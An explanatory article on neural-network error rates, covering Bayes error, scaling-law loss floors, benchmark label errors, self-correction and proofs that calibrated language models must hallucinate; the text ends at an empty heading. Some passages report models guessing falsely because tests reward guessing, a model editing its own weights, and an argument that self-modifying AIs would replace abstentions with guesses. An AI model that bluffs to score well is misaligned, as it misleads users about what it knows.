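# Error rates in neural networks and the limits of self-correction

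## Errors, faults and what self-correction means

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Neural networks recognise images, transcribe speech and, as language models, answer questions and write software. A system's error rate is the share of cases in which its output is wrong. Error rates have fallen a long way over the past decade, but they rarely reach zero outside narrow tasks. People disagree about whether the remaining errors can ever be eliminated, and about whether a network could remove them itself, an ability loosely called self-correction.

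### Training and sampling

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The numbers from the last layer are the network's output. An image classifier, for example, outputs one score per category.

Before training, the weights are random and the scores are useless. Training requires examples labelled with the desired output and a loss, a formula whose value is larger the further the network's output is from the desired one. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how much a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss on the current batch of examples. Each weight then moves slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with another batch. Nobody chooses the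 individual weights, and the procedure does not guarantee good behaviour on inputs unlike the examples.

A language model learns in the same way, and its task is to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a text. It outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To produce an answer, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating these steps until the answer ends. This process, called sampling, can produce different answers to the same question on different runs. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) describes a model that was asked three times for a person's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. It gave July 3rd, June 15th and January 1st, but the real birthday is in autumn. A plausible but false statement like these is called a hallucination.

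### What an error rate measures

Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, give a definition of accuracy that shows how many things the number depends on:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_{x} D(x) \sum_{y} M_\theta(y\mid x)\, g(x,y)$$

Here D(x) is the chance of drawing problem x from the chosen set, and M(y|x) is the chance that the model, with weights θ, answers it with y. The grader g gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The error rate is one minus this sum. A model's error rate therefore depends on the inputs, the grading standard and the sampling settings.

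The choice of standard can affect a measured error rate more than anything else does. In one of their set-ups, Fan and colleagues gave a model with 27 billion weights up to 4,096 tokens to solve each maths problem, and counted an answer as wrong if the model had not finished when the tokens ran out. The model ran out of tokens on 80.5% of its answers, and 96% of the answers it finished were right. Its error rate was therefore about 81% under the official grading, but 4% among finished answers.

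Even for an image classifier, the measured error rate depends on the quality of the labels. In ImageNet, the best-known benchmark for the task, a system sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and each photograph has one official label. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the labels of its validation set in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* and found about 12% of them incorrect. A third of the images (33.3%) fit more than one category, such as a photograph of a desk with both a keyboard and a mouse, and 3.8% contain no object from any of the categories. With the new labels, measured accuracy for the same networks rose by up to 1.2% for conventional classifiers and by 5–6% for language models that accept images.

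The corrected labels are also not quite independent of the models they are used to judge. In a similar effort covering 625 of the categories, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), the annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions for each image while they worked. This prevented many omissions but, as the paper acknowledges, may also have introduced bias.

The birthday question has a plain factual answer, but the grader still has to decide how to score "I don't know". Suppose two chatbots face 100 questions and each knows the answers to 60. One guesses at the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other says "I don't know" 40 times. The guesser wins 64 to 60 if the grader awards a point per right answer, but it does far worse if the grader counts false statements, because it made 36 and the other made none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues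 (2025) argue that models guess when uncertain because training and evaluation reward them for it. According to a count reported by Naru News, nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know".

### Faults, failures, specifications and verifiers

Engineers had a vocabulary for this well before modern language models. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define a failure as an event in which what a system delivers deviates from correct service. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause", and it can lie dormant for years until some input activates it. (They keep the word "error" for the bad internal state in between. Machine-learning researchers use "error" for the wrong output itself, which makes it a kind of failure.)

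Fan and colleagues deliberately introduced a fault into a copy of their 27-billion-weight model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix, in layer 30 of 64, with random noise. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems, while the intact model solved 58.5%. Unlike this fault, the false birthday has no specific location in the model, as far as anyone can tell. A bug in an ordinary program usually sits on a line that a programmer can find, but no single weight contains the wrong date, and the most likely cause is something missing from the training text.

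A specification defines the correct output for each input precisely enough to check against. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a system can fail either by not meeting its specification or by meeting one that misdescribes what people wanted. ImageNet's labels show how the second kind of failure happens. If a classifier answers "mouse" for the photograph of the desk when the official label is "keyboard", it violates the specification but has not made a mistake. Developers who trained it to stop giving that answer would introduce a fault.

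A verifier is anything that accepts or rejects outputs, and it is sound if it never accepts a wrong one. A verifier that rejects everything is sound, so a useful one must also accept most right answers. The maths grader above compares a final answer with a reference answer, so it only works on problems that somebody has already solved. A program that checks formal proofs step by step needs no reference answer, which is a large part of why mathematics has become a favourable case for AI. Both kinds of verifier enforce the specification they are given, even if it is a bad one.

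### Three meanings of "cannot be eliminated"

The claim that some errors cannot be eliminated has at least three readings, and a lot of argument comes from sliding between them.

It may mean that no predictor could avoid the error, because the input doesn't contain enough information. If 70% of readers call a certain sentence "annoyed" and 30% call it "angry", and the official label comes from one reader picked at random, nothing can be right about that sentence more than 70% of the time. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) expresses the general point as a sum:

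$$\mathcal{L} = H(Y\mid X) + \mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}(P_{Y\mid X}\,\|\,Q_{Y\mid X})\big]$$

The loss on the left is the sum of two parts. H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the right output Y that remains once the input X is known, and no model can reduce it. The other part measures how far the model's probabilities Q are from the true ones P. It is never negative, so the loss can't fall below H(Y|X).

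Floors like this are real but hard to measure. On GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled by emotion, *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) attributes at least about a third of the evaluation error to irreducible ambiguity. It advises against relying on any single estimate of the floor, because its results depended heavily on the estimator. Chatbots face a similar problem whenever two users type the same words but want different things. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) derives a minimum error for that situation from the limited information a prompt carries.

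Or the claim may mean that no learner could avoid the error with the data it has. If the birthday appears nowhere in the training text, no training method will recover it, even though the date is not random and anyone with the birth certificate could answer. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) studies the same gap in economic forecasting, where the outcome is a predictable part plus noise. It compares a forecaster who knows the predictable part exactly with one who must estimate it from a finite record, and defines the limit to learning as the difference in how much of the variation each can explain.

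In the weakest sense, an error is unavoidable if present methods don't avoid it. Fan and colleagues studied a model that, on one problem, repeated a single sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens. A small uniform change to one type of weight made such unfinished answers less common, so neither the problem nor the training data made the failure inevitable. Errors that go away with a larger network are also unavoidable only in this sense.

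These limits shift when the situation does. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) cites earlier work for the observation that where an uncertainty comes from and whether anyone can reduce it are separate matters. A chatbot that asks "which of these did you mean?" has changed its own input, and the minimum error for the original prompt no longer applies. And a limit on right answers is not a limit on false statements. No learner could have supplied the birthday, but any system able to say "I don't know" could have avoided the three wrong dates. (The proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods turn partly on what they assume about this option.)

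### Four things called self-correction

"Self-correction" is an equally loose term. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found researchers using it for everything from a model refining its own answer unaided to a model working with search engines and code interpreters. They define it as refining answers while a model is running, and exclude voting among several samples. In the wider debate, the term covers at least four activities.

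A system can flag a doubtful answer or withhold it. Withholding an answer is called abstention. Abstention requires some usable sign of doubt, and it reduces the number of false statements without increasing the number of correct answers.

To revise an answer, a model usually writes a response, then feedback on that response, then a new response based on the feedback. This is called intrinsic self-correction if no outside information about whether the first response was right enters at any stage. Kamoi and colleagues, whose survey runs to May 2024, found no reliable evidence that prompting alone makes intrinsic self-correction work on general tasks, but found good results where reliable outside feedback exists. Models have changed a great deal since then, so these findings may not apply to current ones.

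A correction can change the model's weights, so that it outlasts the conversation. Normally the developer does this by training the model further. Fan and colleagues instead let the 27-billion-weight model edit its own weights through a Python session, with training algorithms blocked. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems the model had not seen. In five of the eight sessions of that kind it withdrew its edit, and a smaller model from the same family submitted an edit that cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. The success is striking but narrow. The model worked from graded answers, which gave it outside information about what was right, and the failure it tried to fix was running out of tokens, which is quite different from having learned something false.

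Lastly, several copies of a model, or several different models, can vote, debate or criticise one another.

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. In the birthday example, abstaining would have prevented the error, while revising could only have replaced one wrong date with another. Comparing the three runs would have shown that the model was guessing, but not what the correct date was.

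In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026), researchers gave each model the statements from its own medical answers that a judge had flagged as hallucinations, and asked it to rewrite them. Every model but one made use of the corrections, including DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, yet that model fabricated more on one set of medical questions when it collaborated with other models. The likely reason, which the paper doesn't claim to have established, is that collaborating models must first find the errors, and models are worse at finding errors than at repairing them. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise treats judging a reasoning step and rewriting it as separate skills to train, and warns that mistakes in the two may compound.

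### Permanent property or passing defect?

Some writers hold that learned systems will always make errors. Parra Moyano (2025), in *LLMs will hallucinate forever*, calls hallucination "not a bug to be fixed, but a fundamental feature" of how language models operate, and cites Kalai and colleagues in support. Kalai and colleagues' diagnosis doesn't require so strong a conclusion, since people can change how tests award points. The blog post *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* reaches the same view without appealing to noise or to language models in particular. It argues that knowledge comes mostly from trying things and seeing what happens. A system attempting something radically new has no existing knowledge to rely on, so it will fail at first, however intelligent it is.

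The opposing camp expects a capable enough system to find and fix its own errors. *Increasingly bizarre typos?*, a post on the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving's blog, bases this on a result about unreliable hardware. If each component fails rarely enough, moderate redundancy brings the failure rate of the whole system exponentially close to zero. For instance, if three components that each fail 10% of the time vote, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If three such trios vote, the majority is wrong about 0.2% of the time. The post adds that checking reasoning for mistakes often takes much less work than producing it, so a self-designed AI could apply the same method to its reasoning whenever a decision mattered. A commenter on *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes* agrees that mistakes "will almost completely disappear" at extreme levels of intelligence, because such a mind could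 learn from detailed simulations and would need far less trial and error in the world.

The voting calculation assumes that components fail independently. Copies of one network share their weights and may well share their mistakes, and voting can't supply a fact that all of them lack. However, an error rate that never reaches zero could still be negligible, such as one in a billion, and most of the arguments that some error is permanent don't establish how large it must be.

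Irving also concedes in the post that "error" is a fuzzy concept for human-like intelligence, which may be the hardest problem for optimists about self-correction. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that smarter AIs will probably learn to modify themselves, and expects them to fix what they themselves count as flaws. For example, a chatbot that judged itself by a test that gives no credit for "I don't know" would count its abstentions as flaws and fix them by guessing.

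## Errors caused by noise, limited data and limited models

The lowest error rate any predictor can reach depends on how much information the inputs contain about the right answers. Suppose that 1,000 patients have identical results on all of a clinic's tests, and that 100 of them are ill. A program given only the test results cannot tell these patients apart, even with more training data or a larger network. It makes 100 errors if it calls them all healthy, 900 if it calls them all ill, and on average somewhere in between if it mixes the two answers at random.

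Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. For a given input x, the best available strategy is to name the most probable answer y, which is wrong with a probability of one minus that answer's probability. The Bayes error is the average over all inputs:

$$\text{Bayes error} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_y P(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

For these patients it is 10%. The formula counts every mistake equally, so the rule with the lowest error rate tells all 100 ill patients that they are healthy. A doctor might well prefer a rule that makes more mistakes of a less harmful kind.

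Now suppose the clinic buys a new test, which comes out positive for 90 of the 100 ill patients and 45 of the 900 healthy ones. The best rule is to diagnose illness whenever the new test is positive. This rule is wrong about 45 healthy people and 10 ill ones, an error rate of 5.5%. The patients and the disease haven't changed, so the 10% floor was due to the old measurements.

### A floor for one set of inputs

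Yan and Rahal (2025) argue in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* that claims of "irreducible" error are "entirely conditional on information sets". In their scheme, a prediction of any kind can miss because someone measured the inputs or the outcome badly, because the model is imperfect, or because the outcome is partly random. Only the error from randomness would remain with perfect measurement and a perfect model. They add that nobody can know how much of today's error comes from randomness, because finding out would require measuring everything relevant.

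Researchers can't always collect the missing input. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) examines children who appear identical in a dataset but whose lives turn out differently. In some cases, the researchers could have recorded the difference but didn't, or recorded it in categories that were too coarse. In others, the decisive event happened after data collection ended. Better surveys would help with the first two problems, but a forecast made on a fixed date can't use an event that hasn't happened yet.

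In *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, Cortes, Jackel and Chiang made an early attempt to measure the lowest error rate that learning machines could reach on a given database. They used 21 days of error records to predict whether a long-distance communication path in AT&T's network would have serious trouble in the following week. About 33% of their 16,325 examples ended in trouble, so always predicting "no trouble" would be wrong about 33% of the time. They trained neural networks of increasing size and estimated the error each would reach with unlimited data by averaging its error on the training examples and its error on new examples. The estimates levelled off at 24% as the networks grew. A quite different kind of learner levelled off at 25%, and they conjectured that the database limits any learning machine to about 75% accuracy.

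The two methods agreed, which is decent evidence that a larger learner wouldn't have helped. However, Cortes and colleagues had first averaged the records, which had 15-minute resolution, into daily figures, and this smoothed out the bursts in which the faults came. Their 25% is the lower limit on the error rate for the daily averages, and the full database might allow a lower one.

A more direct method is to ask many people to label the same input and treat their disagreement as the uncertainty in the answer. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a case where this fails. CIFAR-10 is a collection of photographs that were, in effect, labelled before they were shrunk. For a later version, about 50 people labelled each shrunken image. The lowest possible error rate, as calculated from their disagreement,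 was higher than the error rate of an actual network, which was 0.05% on a two-class version of the task. No predictor can beat the true lowest rate, so the estimate was too high, mostly because people find tiny images hard to recognise.

### What adds to the Bayes error

Trained networks usually do worse than the best possible predictor. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, bound the excess by a sum:

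$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(\text{trained network})\big]-\mathcal{L}^{*}\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_{\text{app}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{sta}}+\mathcal{E}_{\text{opt}}$$

Here L is the average loss on new inputs, and L* is the lowest value any predictor could reach. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, L* is the Bayes error.

The approximation error, E_app, is how far the best network in the chosen family falls short of the best possible predictor. A straight line can't follow a curve, and a small network can't represent every pattern that a large one can. Adding weights or using a better-suited design reduces this error. Classical theorems show that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, so the error limits networks of a given size, not networks in general.

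The statistical error, E_sta, arises because training uses a finite sample, so a network can fit accidents of the sample that don't hold elsewhere. More data shrinks it, sometimes very slowly. In one standard setting that Jiao and colleagues analyse, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to

$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$$

where n is the number of examples, d is the number of input variables and β measures how smooth the target function is. With β = 1 and one input variable, halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. With ten variables it takes 64 times as much, and with a hundred it takes about two quadrillion times as much. Photographs have thousands of input variables and networks learn from them anyway, because real data has much more structure than the formula assumes. For language models, facts that appear once or never in the training text are an extreme case of statistical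 error.

The optimisation error, E_opt, arises when training stops at weights that are not the best ones for the training examples. Longer training or a better algorithm reduces it. Theory handles this part of the error worst. Much of the analysis that Jiao and colleagues review assumes that it is zero, and their complete guarantees apply to networks with a special parallel structure.

A bigger network does not necessarily need more data, because newer bounds limit the size of the weights instead of their number and hold for networks of any width. Textbooks, however, often present the first two terms as a trade-off, in which a larger family of models lowers the approximation error and raises the statistical error. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) describes this as the common view. The formula can't be used to assign a particular wrong answer to one cause, because it is an inequality.

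### The constant in the scaling law

The best-known attempt to put numbers on these terms comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. (This β is unrelated to the smoothness above.) L is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. For example, −ln p is 0.69 when p is 50%. The term with N is the approximation error. The term with D combines statistical and optimisation error, because the models typically saw each text only once before training stopped. E is the value L would have with unlimited weights and data, and Hoffmann and colleagues identify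 it with the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of natural text.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. When they refitted the formula to these points, they could not reproduce the original constants.

| Constant | Original fit (2022) | Refit (2024), with standard error |
|---|---|---|
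| E | 1.69 | 1.82 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 482.0 (124.6) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.35 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.4 (1,293.2) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.37 (0.02) |

In the original work, the fitting program stopped too early, and rounding the constants made the fit even worse. The original paper also reported uncertainty ranges so narrow that, by Besiroglu and colleagues' calculation, they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The practical advice held up better, since the refit gives a recommended ratio of about 20 training tokens per weight, the same ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had used for their own large model, Chinchilla.

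The correction changes the estimate of how much loss is left to remove. For Chinchilla, which had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 with the original constants and about 1.97 with the new ones. The part of the loss above the floor falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

Work from 2025 and 2026 makes the floor look even less certain. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined four published sets of training runs and searched for other constants that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. When they extended the resulting curves to much larger models, the estimates of how much computation a given loss would take differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions got worse as the gap between the fitted models and the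 predicted ones grew. Estimating the floor requires extrapolating even further, to a model of infinite size.

The estimated floor also depends on the shape of the formula. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models on computer code. The formula above gave a floor of 0.22. A more flexible formula fitted the same runs somewhat better, with an average error of 0.82% instead of 1.03%, and gave a floor of zero. The largest fitted model had only 3.8 billion weights, so these runs aren't enough to tell which is right. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use a range rather than a single value, from 0.260 to 0.334 per byte.

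### Why E is not a rate of wrong answers

The ideal language model's loss of 1.69 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for the token that actually came next. The remaining 82% is not an error rate, because a correct answer can often be worded in several ways. If a model asked for 17 + 25 begins its reply with "42", "The", "Adding" or "17", each a quarter of the time, even a perfect predictor has a loss of 1.39 on the first token, yet every reply can go on to give the right sum. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* makes the same point about code, where many programs with different variable names and layouts meet one specification, so the text is unpredictable even when the correct behaviour is fixed.

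A low average loss can also hide a wrong answer. If a model gives the correct digit a probability of only 1% at one crucial step of a 1,000-token solution, the loss at that token is 4.6 nats. This adds less than 0.005 to the average, but the final answer is almost certainly wrong.

Even as a measure of unpredictability, E depends on the input. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) treats the uncertainty about the next token as a property of the text and of how many earlier tokens the predictor can see. Extra context plays the same role here as the clinic's new test. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that the uncertainty was still falling as the context grew to around 10,000 characters of web text, with no sign of a plateau, although poetry seemed to reach one. Claude Shannon, the founder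 of information theory, had thought that it levelled off after about 100 characters. Scheibner and colleagues note that their results are consistent with an old conjecture that the uncertainty per character eventually falls to zero, though the decline is very slow.

E is therefore mostly the unpredictability of text given a certain amount of context, plus whatever the fitted formula gets wrong.

### Wrong labels in the test

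Wrong labels like ImageNet's can also put a floor under measured error rates. Suppose a test has two possible answers per question and its key is wrong on a random share ν of the questions. A model that is truly wrong on a share e will have a measured error rate of

$$e(1-\nu)+(1-e)\nu$$

With ν = 5%, a perfect model has a measured error rate of 5%. Halving a model's true error rate from 2% to 1% lowers its measured error rate only from 6.8% to 5.9%.

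Wrong labels are common in test sets. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, cites a 2021 estimate by Northcutt and colleagues that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average across ten standard test sets, and another estimate of 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. The Jais team ran its own audit, in which three models reviewed every question that at least one of a separate group of strong models had failed. The audit removed 5.3% of 69,168 questions, including 18.2% of those in one medical set. It could not catch a wrong answer key if all the strong models agreed with it. The reviewers were also AI models, which may miss the same errors.

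Automated checks can miss most of the wrong labels in a dataset. Seven annotators spent about two years reviewing RVL-CDIP, a benchmark of scanned document pages, and found wrong or doubtful labels on 11.8% of the test pages (*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, 2026). A common automated method estimated 2–6% and found at most 23% of the wrong labels. The method flags labels to which a trained model assigns a low probability, but a model trained on labels with a consistent mistake learns to assign the wrong labels a high probability.

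For the same reason, label errors don't always make a model look worse than it is. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score the answers of other models. One reward model agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. It had probably seen the test data or adapted too closely to it. A model that answers such questions correctly loses marks. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) reports 191 confirmed errors among 8,552 test pairs in a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot replies, and most of these errors mark the better reply as the worse one. The score at which models level off on a benchmark may therefore depend as much on errors in the answer key as on the difficulty of the task.

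### When the Bayes error is zero

The Bayes error of addition is zero because two whole numbers completely determine their sum. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* classes arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code as tasks with zero Bayes error. It compares benchmarks on which the best models' scores have bunched together, a sign that progress has stalled. Among these benchmarks, the top scores are nearly perfect in mathematics but well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks. That fits the theory, although graders who disagree about good writing would produce the same pattern.

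Any remaining arithmetic errors must come from the network or from how people run it. There are about 80 quintillion pairs of ten-digit numbers, far more than the number of tokens in Chinchilla's training text, so the network can't memorise the answers and has to learn a procedure. Several procedures may agree on nearly all the training examples but differ on rare cases, such as a carry that runs through every digit. More varied examples reduce this statistical error. Training can also settle on weights that only approximate the right procedure, even when better weights exist. For numbers of a fixed length, better weights do exist. An engineer could, for example, set the weights of a small network by hand so that it adds any two ten-digit numbers exactly. Longer numbers need more computation, which a network of fixed size can do only by writing out intermediate steps.

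Sampling adds a source of error that the three-part sum leaves out. The usual output layer gives every token a probability above zero, so a program that samples from these probabilities will sometimes pick a wrong digit even if the most probable token is always right. Always taking the most probable token would remove this error, but it would not help when that token is wrong.

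## Proofs that language models must sometimes state falsehoods

A program that samples from a language model will eventually state a falsehood, because the model gives every text a probability above zero. Kalai and Vempala (2023) mention this argument in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* but set it aside, since the probability of a falsehood may be too small to matter. They and later researchers looked for stronger results, such as a minimum rate of false statements or a question that every model must get wrong. Their theorems all depend on assumptions that some possible system violates, and most disputes about the theorems are about those assumptions.

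### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala consider facts that follow no rule. Their example is a sentence about what a named woman had for lunch last Tuesday, where she had it and why. Nobody could work out from other text whether such a sentence is true. They call any plausible statement of this kind a factoid, whether it is true or false. They assume ideal training text, made up of n documents drawn independently from one unchanging source, each with at most one factoid and none with a false one. The trained model produces documents without a prompt, and its hallucination rate is the share of these that contain a false factoid.

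Even a very large training set lacks some of the facts that the source could produce. The missing mass is the probability that the next document from the source states a fact absent from the training text. It can't be observed directly, but Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a simple way to estimate it, which is to divide the number of facts that appear exactly once by the number of training documents. This works because if one document is removed from the training set at random, its fact is new compared with the rest exactly when that fact appeared only once. So if 2,000 of 10,000 lunch reports state facts that appear only once, about 20% of further reports will state something new.

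The other ingredient is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala carry this idea over to a model that generates text. Let p be the source's distribution over factoids and g the model's. The model is calibrated if the factoids can be divided into groups so that, for every factoid y in a group B,

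$$g(y)=\frac{p(B)}{|B|}$$

A calibrated model gives each group the right total probability and spreads it evenly within the group. An exact copy of the source is calibrated, but so is a model that gives every factoid the same probability, which means calibration doesn't require much knowledge. Mis measures how far a model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The theorem also needs false factoids to vastly outnumber true ones, as the lunches a person didn't eat outnumber the ones she did. And given the training text, all unseen factoids must be equally likely to be true and must have the same expected frequency in the source. (A weaker version of the theorem tolerates moderate differences.) People who eat the same lunch in the same place every day violate this assumption, because a model can learn their habits. Under these conditions, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

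$$\text{hallucination rate}\;\ge\;\widehat{MF}-\text{Mis}-\frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta}-\sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here MF is the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass, and e⁻ˢ is the largest possible number of facts per falsehood. Suppose MF is 20%, there are a million falsehoods for every fact, the training set has a million documents and δ is 1%. The last two terms then total less than 0.7 percentage points, and a perfectly calibrated model must hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its documents.

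The idea behind the proof is that a calibrated model must give statements it has not seen roughly as much total probability as the source gives unseen facts, an amount called the missing mass. The model can't distinguish the unseen facts from the far more numerous unseen falsehoods, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala argue that even a training set the size of the web contains many facts only once, because public meeting notes and minor online posts are full of unremarkable facts that nobody repeats, and because developers deliberately remove duplicates. In many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays roughly constant however large the sample grows.

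The bound does not apply to facts that repeat in the training data or follow a rule. A model can learn the rules that determine inequalities such as 572 < 120523. The titles of research articles appear on CVs, in indexes and on institutional web pages, so few of them occur only once. By this analysis, invented references, a notorious kind of hallucination, must have another cause, such as a network too small to store all the titles. Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their theorem as a proof that hallucination is inevitable, because further training can reduce it, though this makes the model less well calibrated.

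### From judging text to writing it

Kalai and colleagues later extended the result to prompts, abstentions and other kinds of errors. They did this by comparing writing valid text with judging whether a given text is valid. In the judging task, half of the texts come from the training source and are all valid, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random.

Any language model can serve as a judge. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and otherwise rejects it. If the judge is wrong about a share err_iiv of the texts ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then the share of errors in the text the same model generates satisfies

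$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

where |V| is the number of valid texts. The δ here is a new quantity, a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the texts it accepts and the total that the source gives to the same texts.

The proof covers the two mistakes a judge can make, accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. The judge accepts a text when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If the judge accepts many errors, the model therefore generates many. If it rejects many valid texts, the rejected texts have a large total probability under the source, and a calibrated model must give them the same total. Each rejected text has a model probability of at most 1/|E|, so the |V| valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total,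 and the rest falls on errors.

Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training text, and the source always answers a question about it with a date. A model with no information about the birthday gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The inequality then gives a minimum error rate of 363/364, or 99.7%. Random guessing is wrong 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

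The same inequality also applies to errors that don't come from missing facts. Until the 1990s, many language models predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model can't tell whether "out of" should lead to "her mind" or "his mind" when the only clue is a "she" or "he" at the start of the sentence. When the two sentences are equally likely, it errs at least half the time. A model that uses more of the preceding words avoids this error, so the error comes from the older models' design rather than from a limit on learning.

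### The birthday theorem

For facts without a pattern, Kalai and colleagues obtain a more specific result. Each question c has one right answer, picked at random from the possible ones, and the source may sometimes reply "I don't know" instead of giving it. A question is a singleton if it receives an actual answer exactly once in the N training examples. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any learning method satisfies

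$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{\min_c|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c. They also describe an efficient, perfectly calibrated method that satisfies, again with a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{err}\;\le\;\text{sr}-\frac{\text{sr}}{\max_c|E_c|+1}+\frac{13}{\sqrt N}$$

Suppose the training text contains 100 million examples about birthdays and 20% of them are singletons. With 364 wrong dates per person, the lower bound on a calibrated model's error rate is 18.0%, and the upper bound for the efficient method is 20.1%. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20% and say that a base model, meaning one trained only to predict text, should err on at least that share of birthday facts. The correction terms shrink slowly as the number of examples grows, so with only a million examples the lower bound is 7.7%.

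The 20% is an average over questions, weighted by how often each occurs in the training text. Albert Einstein's birthday comes up often, and models get it right. For people whose birthdays never appeared, nearly every date models give is wrong.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) give the proof in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of this work published in *Nature*. The key step is to imagine that the birthdays missing from the training data are drawn at random after training. This changes nothing for the learner, which never saw them, and shows that no training method could have favoured the right dates. The method that reaches the upper bound stores every answer it has seen. For any other question, it abstains as often as the source does and otherwise picks a date at random.

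That method also shows why adding plenty of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't help. A calibrated model learns how often people say it, but this doesn't teach it to say so when the model itself lacks the answer.

A model that answers questions about the people in its training data and responds "I don't know" about everyone else makes no false statements. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the source answers many of the questions on which the model abstains. The model's δ therefore equals the missing mass, about 20%, and the lower bound falls to zero or below. An even simpler program can avoid false statements by using a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else.

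The theorem's force therefore depends on whether real models are calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that base models should be. If δ were not zero, the model could reduce its training loss by scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together, and training tends to make such easy improvements. OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam and that later training made it less so. These results are consistent with the argument, although they concern a different kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and attribute its persistence after further training largely to tests that reward guessing.

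The theorem shows that no learner could supply the missing birthdays from the data it has. But the false dates are unavoidable only for a model that reproduces the statistics of its source, so they result from a current method.

### When a model says anything new

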